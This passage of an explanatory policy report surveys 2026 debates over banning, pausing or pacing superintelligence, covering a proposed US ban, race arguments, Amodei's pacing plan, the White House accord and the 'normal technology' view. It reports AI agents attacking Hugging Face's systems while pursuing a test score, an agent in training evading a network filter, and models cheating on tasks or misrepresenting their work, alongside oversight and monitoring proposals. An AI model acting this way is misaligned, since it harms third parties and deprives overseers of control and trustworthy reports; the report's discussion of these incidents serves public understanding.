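The rule against modifying models could backfire. If a company discovered in the second month of the pause that its released chatbot was giving good advice on making nerve gas, its engineers would want to retrain it at once. The department is supposed to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but it might not yet have the staff to do so.

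### The vague definition

Critics say people could go to prison under this bill without knowing what it forbids. Caleb Max, head of the National Artificial Intelligence Association, which favours business-friendly AI laws, called its penalties poorly defined and probably unconstitutional, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence might cover almost any improvement in AI, and a poker program that bluffs might count as deceiving humans.

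Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. Roughly, people act recklessly when they know of a serious risk and ignore it. An engineer who trained a new model despite suspecting that it might greatly speed up AI research could be prosecuted, even if she had only wanted to build a better spreadsheet assistant.

Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. Doctors, for example, must avoid negligence, although no statute lists every negligent act. ControlAI, which campaigns for safeguards, defends the part of the definition about overpowering the federal government. It says this wording targets AI that could cause extinction, and that no one has to specify in advance how such a system would work.

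These replies work well for licensing, because a company that was unsure about its model could ask the department before starting, and at worst the department would refuse. They are less convincing for a crime that carries 20 years in prison. The sponsors could fix much of this problem by punishing only those who defied a specific order from the department.

### Recognizing a forbidden system in time

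Even with a perfect definition of superintelligence, regulators could not be sure whether a model would meet it until the company had trained the model. They could see how many chips the company planned to use and what data it had collected, but these are only rough guides to what the finished system could do. Once the model is trained, nobody should test whether it can overthrow the government by letting it try, because it might succeed.

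The sponsors want to ban precursors to superintelligence so that development stops earlier, while the warning signs are visible and people are still in charge. Yampolskiy similarly says that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

The ban may already cover existing AI. The sponsors claimed in their announcement that models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the bill's list. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of this acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill forbids automating research without that qualification. Max likewise says that some executives could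 claim to have crossed the line already, which would make the bill a de facto ban on AI.

The sponsors could accept all of this. If the last safe moment comes before AI takes over AI research, a law that exempted systems already doing that research would come too late. This position is coherent but hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI. The bill would allow a small model that reads X-rays, but it might ban the assistants that millions of people use.

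### Who decides that it is safe

The Statement calls for broad scientific consensus but doesn't specify who would determine whether it exists. An independent panel could survey researchers every year and require, say, nine in ten to agree. Someone would still have to decide who counts as a researcher. Excluding everyone who works for an AI company would leave out many of the people who know the systems best, but including them would mean surveying people whose salaries could depend on the result.

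The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, so only Congress could lift the ban. For less powerful systems, the department would decide when to end the pause, with advice from a board of scientists. The secretary in charge would be a member of the president's cabinet, so Donald Trump, who has promised to encourage superintelligence, could nominate someone who would write weak rules quickly and end the pause within months. Opponents of AI could instead prolong the pause, perhaps for years, by refusing to fund enough staff. The board could embarrass a secretary who ignored the evidence, but it could not overrule the secretary's decision.

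### Checking on other countries

Some critics oppose any mandatory American pause without an international agreement, because an American law cannot stop a Chinese company. Casar replied, according to Roll Call, that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for regulating American companies, but it does not explain how anyone would restrain Chinese ones.

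Sanders has a better answer, which is that Cold War rivals managed to agree on arms treaties. He told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", was smart enough to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist. The bill would direct the new department and the State Department to seek agreements banning superintelligence, and would use export controls to slow anyone who refused.

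The comparison with arms control is useful but incomplete. Inspectors could count missiles, whereas a trained model is a file that someone can copy onto a disk. Training is easier to monitor because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. An agreement could therefore start with large data centres, where inspectors would compare the chips' records with what the operator had declared. It would be harder to detect training in a secret data centre, or forbidden training mixed with permitted work in a declared one.

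Two people who want a deal with China have asked for something similar. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted an "enforceable, verifiable" deal but declined to endorse the bill. The two governments were much further from such a deal. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he had proposed a way for each country to warn the other about serious AI incidents, which would involve no inspection.

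### Cheaper training

Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today and that improvements halve this number every year. After four years, training the same model would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, and its makers could do so without crossing the bill's threshold.

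The bill allows for this by having the secretary adjust the threshold every year. Its bans on superintelligence and on precursors depend on what a system can do, so a dangerous model would remain illegal however little compute it took. But such a model would be hard to find. Each time the threshold fell, the department would have to watch more companies, then universities, and perhaps eventually anyone with a roomful of chips, which would make enforcement more intrusive.

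Cheaper training is therefore a stronger objection to a permanent ban than to a pause. A government might monitor a few dozen data centres for ten years while researchers worked on control, but it would find it much harder to enforce a ban for a century if people could train a superintelligence at home.

### The benefits people would give up

Some good evidence supports the claim that narrower tools can deliver most of the benefits. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has greatly helped biologists and cannot plan to seize power. But narrow tools are not always safe, since a system trained only on chemistry could still design a poison. General models are also useful in ways that narrow tools are not. The Associated Press reports that the most advanced ones can now solve complex problems with many steps on their own. A ban limited to superintelligence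 would permit such models, but the bill's pause and its ban on precursors might not.

Casar has expressed excitement about "medical breakthroughs" from AI, and the main drawback of waiting is that future breakthroughs would come later. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 per cent of the eight billion alive. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would mean losing that many people. The delay would be worth it if researchers used the year to reduce the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

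Someone who puts the danger at 10 per cent, and thinks a year's research would remove a tenth of it, should therefore favour a year's delay. If the danger is one in a thousand, even removing all of it would save too few lives to justify the delay. A permanent ban is harder to justify in this way. Removing a 10 per cent danger entirely would save as many lives, on average, as about 13 years of delay would lose, and the ban would go on losing lives after that. The calculation leaves out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Counting them considerably strengthens the case for waiting.

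### The bill's prospects

The House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, but they have not agreed on what to pass, and Trump could veto any bill they passed. According to the Associated Press, proposals with wider support include federal safety standards, independent evaluation of frontier models and mandatory incident reporting.

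Maria Cantwell, the Democrat whom TRT Haber expected to lead the Commerce Committee if her party won the Senate, has been working on her own bill and stresses independent testing and an international strategy. Even modest measures have had trouble passing. Republican senator John Kennedy tried to pass a bill requiring AI companies to have an emergency off switch, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it.

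Casar has since suggested a narrower ban. In November 2026 he wrote "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X, and told a podcast that a "skinny bill" against it might win some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, which Reason says uses the term once and never defines it. A skinny bill would need to define it. If the definition covered any use of AI to improve AI, an engineer couldn't ask Claude to fix one bug in the code that trains its successor, and the law would stop a great deal of ordinary programming. But if the law required only that a human be in charge, a company could let AI do all the research and have an employee approve it as a formality.

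## The case for continuing, to win the race or to lead it and slow it by agreement

Many people who oppose a prohibition accept that superintelligence could be dangerous. They object that if a careful company or country stops alone, a hostile or less careful one will build it first. Some conclude that the United States should win the race outright. Others want those in front to stay ahead and use their lead to negotiate an agreement that slows everyone down.

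### The premise both positions share

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that people there "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*. Governments reason the same way about other countries, and Americans usually have China in mind.

The premise holds only if rivals can reach superintelligence without help from whoever stops developing it. That is doubtful in China's case, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones. They train their models on the answers of American models, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods that American laboratories have already paid to test. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely.

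If American laboratories worked at half speed for a year while Chinese laboratories kept going at full speed, the Chinese would gain six months on them and almost close the gap. But Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too, because they would have less new American work to learn from. ChinaTalk expects that limits on computing power or automated research would erase a chunk of the American lead, though probably not all of it. If American companies merely held finished models back for longer, the lead might not shrink at all.

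The United States also has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A year earlier, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety rules would affect the American lead so little that "even the sign is uncertain". The premise is therefore a good reason for the United States not to stop permanently on its own, but a much weaker reason not to slow down for a year.

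The case for continuing also assumes that the rival would be worse. Most Americans would say so about the Chinese government, but it is harder to say which of two American companies is more careful. And if one side paused, its rival might pause too, though that depends partly on whether China is racing at all.

### Winning outright

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race* (2025), usually called the AI Action Plan. In his opening statement, President Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan tells federal agencies to remove rules that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centres and promote American AI abroad. It also supports research on controlling AI systems and tests of the most advanced models for national security risks. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies,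 notes that the plan applies mainly to the government, so it leaves companies largely free to decide how carefully to build.

In the plan, winning mostly means having the largest AI industry and setting the world's technical standards, a contest with no obvious end. Trump's officials have sometimes described a much more final outcome. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

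Sacks's conclusion follows if the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage and can control the machine. If that country gains only a larger share of the software market, being first by a few months matters much less.

Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. He has also said he doesn't want restrictions that would make America "come in second to China".

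His administration has been less hands-off than this suggests. Prothom Alo reports that Washington's concerns about national security have delayed recent releases by Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework under which officials review frontier models, but the framework isn't public. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to publish it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether officials are checking for a loss of control or only for foreign spies and hackers.

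The investor Marc Andreessen made the case for speed in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that the greatest risk of AI was that China, rather than the West, would dominate it globally, and that Western companies should therefore build as fast as they could. He dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people, arguing that it is code that people write, own and control. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, he called it AI's "Sputnik moment", according to 80,000 Hours.

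In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from later in 2023, Andreessen called preventable deaths that result from holding AI back a form of murder. Delay does lead to deaths, but the same reasoning applies to deaths that AI causes. Andreessen's conclusion depends on his view that AI has no motive to harm anyone, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well on a test and needed no such motive.

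### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg gives a different reason for going ahead. He argues that wide access to superintelligence would protect people from whoever controls it. On 10 August 2026 he published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that AI tools should go to "as many people and businesses as possible", according to CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence* (2026). In it he wonders why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs "would rush to build that future". The usual answer is the shared premise. Zuckerberg thinks the danger lies in letting a few institutions control the technology because they claim to be the responsible ones.

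The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* quotes Zuckerberg's main example, a court case. He argues that if only one person has a superintelligent lawyer, they can win without deserving to, but if everyone has one, the advantage disappears and the court can reach fairer decisions faster. He applies the same reasoning to business and cybersecurity.

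The example works because both sides in court get to argue and a judge decides. But if everyone had a superintelligent biologist, one malicious person could ask for a pathogen, and everyone else would have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine before the disease spread. Zuckerberg proposes regulating the physical production of dangerous materials instead of restricting what AI can do. This could help, because a pathogen has to be made before it can infect anyone, but the regulation would have to cover laboratories everywhere.

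Access would not be equal either. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Suppose a tenant is suing a large landlord. Both have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord pays for a thousand times as much computing power, so its lawyer can examine every similar case in the time the tenant's takes to read the lease. Both sides would also depend on Meta, which would own the data centres their lawyers run on. Publishing models for anyone to download would reduce this dependence. Meta has released one called Muse Glimmer, although Griffin and Wagner (2026), in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*, note that over the past year the company has moved towards models it can keep private and charge for.

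Zuckerberg expects large benefits. Biohub, the research organization he and his wife support, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now expects this much sooner. He also predicts faster economic growth and, over time, more employment. Like Trump, he worries about losing ground to China, and he supports continuing to limit exports of advanced chips.

He does propose some safeguards. Laboratories would give the government checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training, so that officials could strengthen vital computer systems before the model is released. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for new models and check whether the company followed them. Neither measure would slow development, and he designed the first to avoid delaying releases.

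### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names Greg Brockman as OpenAI's signatory, while the Associated Press names Sam Altman.

The companies agreed to four layers of oversight. Engineers would monitor models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team and then an outside auditor would check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. If a company's agents started attacking strangers' computers, as OpenAI's did in July, the engineers should notice. If they didn't, the other three layers should reveal that the monitoring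 wasn't working.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, although Trump called it "morally binding". It creates no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It also does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, so a company could keep every promise in it without slowing down.

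The audit requirement is also weakly worded. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the text, which has the auditor assess whether controls "are operating as intended". A company could therefore pass with controls it had designed to be lax. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which might close this gap. They also conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

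Even so, the accord gives critics a written promise to hold the companies to. It is also odd coming from President Trump, who had called fear of AI a hoax two weeks earlier, because the "self-policing" he prefers assumes that the danger is real.

### Spending a lead on safety

Supporters of the second position also fear a worse rival, but they would use up their lead to make time for safety work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to give its first owner an overwhelming military advantage, so he wanted the United States to secure its laboratories against spies and stay well ahead of China. He argued that a healthy lead would give Americans time to get safety right.

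A country with a 24-month lead could spend six months on alignment and still finish 18 months ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would fall behind if it did the same. Aschenbrenner was sceptical of a treaty between equals, because either side could break it and race ahead. He thought the United States should first secure its lead and then offer its rivals a share of the benefits in return for staying out of the race.

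This is a good argument for protecting secrets but a weaker one for speed. The leader has to recognize when to slow down, and there will always be a reason to put it off until after one more model. The lead may also be too short by then. Sacks's figure of six to nine months would leave little time for a slowdown, and he mentioned it as a reason to hurry.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's reasons for staying at the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the second of two essays he published in the autumn of 2026. He hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a safety practice is possible and competition pushes the others to adopt it. He asks people who turn down other companies for Anthropic to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Once a few people have done so, he writes, the other companies become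 much more interested in those practices.

Amodei admits that this strategy has conflicting effects. A leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the whole field. If Anthropic publishes a better safety test in the same month as a better model, rivals may copy the test, but they will certainly try to beat the model.

### Amodei's three steps

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that a careful leader also had to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that companies "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that this does not mean halting training or technical progress.

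Two developments had changed his mind. He writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Anthropic had already given some evidence of this in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The increase shows that the work had changed, though it doesn't mean eight times as much progress.

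The other development was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
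3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would make it possible to check the other promises. If a company promised to stop a training run when the model tried to deceive its testers, outsiders would at present mostly have to take the company's word that it had done so. An evaluator in the building could watch the run, ask the engineers what happened and report if the company failed to stop it. Amodei compares this with banking supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

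The second step faces an obstacle in American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, because such agreements usually raise prices. A promise by OpenAI and Anthropic to release fewer advances could look like a cartel, so Amodei wants the government's support.

For the third step, he describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express. He also wants to deny China advanced chips and the machines that make them. In January he had written that there was "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Chip controls could protect the lead that pacing would use up, but Beijing may not want to negotiate a slowdown with a country that is trying to hold it back. China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese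 AI.

A limit on the speed of AI development would be as hard to check from outside as a ban. The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI model is training its successor looks much like one where a model is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators working inside could tell the difference, but the Chinese government would have to let them in.

Amodei is more persuasive about what researchers could do with extra time than about his plan for China. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about deception or hacking. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do show these faults, so researchers could use an extra year or two to work out the causes and try remedies.

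Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American policy think tank, are more cautious about slowing down. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they warn that it could delay cures and cheap robotic labour. They want the United States to start preparing the means to slow down, while choosing policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also asked only for the means to slow down, whereas Amodei wants to start slowing.

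### How rivals answered

Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He promised that OpenAI would also let in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support too, according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* by the newsletter writer Alberto.

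These endorsements committed the three men to very different things. Altman's promise about evaluators was specific enough to check. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's three words set out no policy. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

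Musk's version would not address Amodei's main worry. If a company automates its research and keeps the resulting models to itself, recursive self-improvement can continue in private. The industry would seem slower to the public, while the gap between the company's models and those everyone else knew about would grow.

Sacks's reply raised the question of whether product liability would be enough without regulation. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed that question, as well as the cures that a long pause might delay. Product liability lets people sue the maker of a faulty product that has harmed them. This works well when the company can pay for the damage it causes, but it gives much less protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue. Amodei later answered that the country needs both liability and regulation.

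### From promises to a law

In November Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks, to test their models and submit to audits, and to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. The speed limits overlap with the "skinny bill" that Greg Casar suggested the same month, though Casar wants a ban.

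Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This is in some tension with his own scale of agreements with China, which has a full pause at the top. A pause that China joined would answer his worry that authoritarian states would build AI first. His other objections to a pause, that AI brings great benefits and that people can build it safely, would still apply.

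The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether he continues because others will, as the shared premise holds, or because he thinks superintelligence is worth building even if they stopped.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. But the evaluators don't get everything an employee would, Zvi writes, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The worry is understandable, since an evaluator who had seen one company's methods might later work with its rival. But limiting access also lets the company decide what the evaluators don't see.

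### What the companies did when safety had a price

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control. According to Prothom Alo, the company's reason was that pausing alone would let less careful rivals take over the industry and make AI development more dangerous overall. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

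Under its new policy, Anthropic is least willing to stop when the race is close. This is consistent with Aschenbrenner's argument, because a company without a lead has no spare time for safety work. But it is a serious weakness in a safety promise, because a close race is also when people are most tempted to cut corners.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This pledge is harder for outsiders to check than the old one, because it depends on what Amodei thinks rather than on whether a particular model has the safeguards it needs. For Anthropic to stop, he would also have to reach a conclusion that would ruin his company.

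The companies did pause some work that summer. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the halt applied to models being prepared for release and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

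Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and within days it said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported. This pause was broader than the one in August and had no end date. OpenAI would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

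These pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks without giving up the race. The premise therefore can't justify continuing a training run that has plainly gone wrong. But two weeks is a small part of even a six-month lead, and the companies stopped after their own systems had misbehaved. Nobody has yet seen what either company would do if safety required a pause so long that it would lose first place.

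### An excuse for every racer

Critics object that any company in the race can use the shared premise to justify continuing. Anthropic can say it must stay ahead of OpenAI, OpenAI can say it must stay ahead of xAI, and all three can point to China. A Chinese laboratory could say the same about the Americans. Each can sincerely believe it is the most careful, though at most one of them can be.

Whether a careful company is right to join the race depends on how much it speeds up the others. Suppose a careless company, left to itself, would build superintelligence with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. A careful company then joins, with an even chance of finishing first and a 10 per cent risk from its own system. If competition makes the careless company hurry and raises its risk to 25 per cent, the overall risk falls to 17.5 per cent, halfway between 10 and 25, and joining was the right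 decision. If the careless company's risk rises to 35 per cent instead, the overall risk rises to 22.5 per cent, and joining made things worse.

Nobody can measure these numbers, and the people estimating them usually work for one of the companies. Zvi thinks Anthropic's participation encourages others to race towards superintelligence and to imitate its safety practices, which he thinks are still far from good enough. If he is right, the benefit of others imitating those practices doesn't make up for the faster race.

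Amodei replies that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. He concedes that the company has made many mistakes, but writes that it has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, it has sometimes accepted commercial losses to be cautious, which a firm using safety purely as an excuse would avoid. This record doesn't show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic, because nobody can observe that alternative.

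### The share offerings

The companies asking for a slowdown also stand to make a lot of money. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public in the United States. The New Indian Express puts the expected value of the listing at more than $2 trillion. OpenAI is likely to go public soon too, and xAI has raised $20 billion from private investors.

Sceptics say that frightening warnings make a product sound powerful and therefore worth investing in. Quartz read an earlier Amodei essay, from January 2026, partly as a "positioning statement" for his company. In that essay, Amodei described the trillions of dollars at stake as a "trap". But a company risks deterring investors when it says that its product might cause a catastrophe and that it wants to improve the product more slowly.

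The companies could gain more from regulation than from fear. Andreessen warned in 2023 that some chief executives would profit if new rules protected them from competition. The New Indian Express makes a similar point, citing the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field, so a collective slowdown could let them keep their places while spending less to defend them. A start-up that needed auditors, embedded evaluators and a team of lawyers before it could train its first large model might never catch up. Amodei even presents it as a benefit of coordinated pacing that developers would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

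Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has led to accusations of hype and regulatory capture. His November proposals are better evidence against the charge of capture than his denials. A company that wanted a cartel would probably ask for one mild federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and says that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both policies would be expensive for Anthropic, though it could afford them more easily than a smaller rival could.

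## The case that the race to superintelligence is the wrong way to see AI

People who want to prohibit superintelligence and people who want to build it first mostly agree that AI companies are getting closer to it. Other critics doubt this, or think superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about. Some say it is too vague or too distant to organize policy around. Others say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing, or that frightening warnings are a form of advertising. These objections are independent, so someone who expects superintelligence next year could still find the warnings self-serving.

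### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to seeing AI as a race to superintelligence is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and institutions can change, probably over decades, and that people can stay in charge throughout. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can still be important.

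They separate stages that are easy to confuse. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. A new language model is an invention. Someone then has to build a legal research tool on it, and someone else has to persuade firms to adopt the tool. Adaptation comes last, when a firm changes how it trains junior lawyers or what it charges clients for, and that takes far longer than installing software.

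Each stage can delay the next. A model that answers 95 legal questions in 100 correctly is an impressive invention, but it makes a poor product if nobody can tell which five answers are wrong. According to remarks on the framework published by O'Reilly, users expect any program to do the same thing every time, and some AI products have failed badly at launch because they didn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore care less about how intelligent a system is than about how much power people give it. A model could beat every expert in the laboratory and still change little until hospitals, courts and banks let it act. There is some support for this view in radiology. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would soon do the job better, a forecast he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, now uses more than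 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has hired 55 per cent more radiologists since he made the forecast, according to the British magazine Prospect.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. Adoption is slow when an inventor has to win over cautious customers, but Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that an AI company can use a better model in its own research almost immediately. AI could therefore improve very quickly inside a few companies while law firms were still negotiating the licence fee. Harm can also occur without adoption, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without its agreement.

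The normal-technology view is therefore much stronger as a forecast about the wider economy than as one about AI research, where a race to superintelligence would take place.

### Doubts about language models

Other sceptics doubt the technology itself. Yann LeCun, who has left Meta to start his own company, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text does not understand the physical world well enough to plan in it. His company is developing a different kind of AI, so he too has a commercial interest in the debate.

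Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that large language models are unreliable on problems unlike their training data. Some people declared that AGI had arrived when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but Marcus disputed this claim, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*.

Both men could be right about AGI and superintelligence could still be close. If language models can't reach it, someone has to find another method, which might take 30 years or might come sooner from a laboratory that already has the chips. Neither view establishes how far language models can go before they stop improving. Few people who thought them a dead end would have predicted Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis.

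### The record of 2025 and 2026

METR times skilled people on a range of computing tasks, then finds how long a task, measured by the time people take, a model can complete half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three and a half minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), though METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its tasks are too short to measure reliably beyond 16 hours.

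The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns against reading METR's time horizon as a measure of general intelligence. It resembles the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. A system with an infinite time horizon would do the kind of task METR uses with perfect reliability, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack creativity, which those tasks don't test.

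Models also now score so close to the top on several benchmarks that the tests no longer separate them. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without instructions, the best models scored under 1 per cent in March 2026. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organizers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used features designed by OpenAI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it wasn't claiming that Astra was AGI. The gap between the two scores supports that caution, because the model was the same both times.

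The companies' own figures on research are the most relevant to a race and the hardest to check. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's claim that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. It also concedes that the eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

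People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* describes a trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed it had made them faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, and today's are far better, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust a survey of enthusiastic engineers.

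The newest models still have clear weaknesses. They sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, as Chan and colleagues note.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence appeared on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

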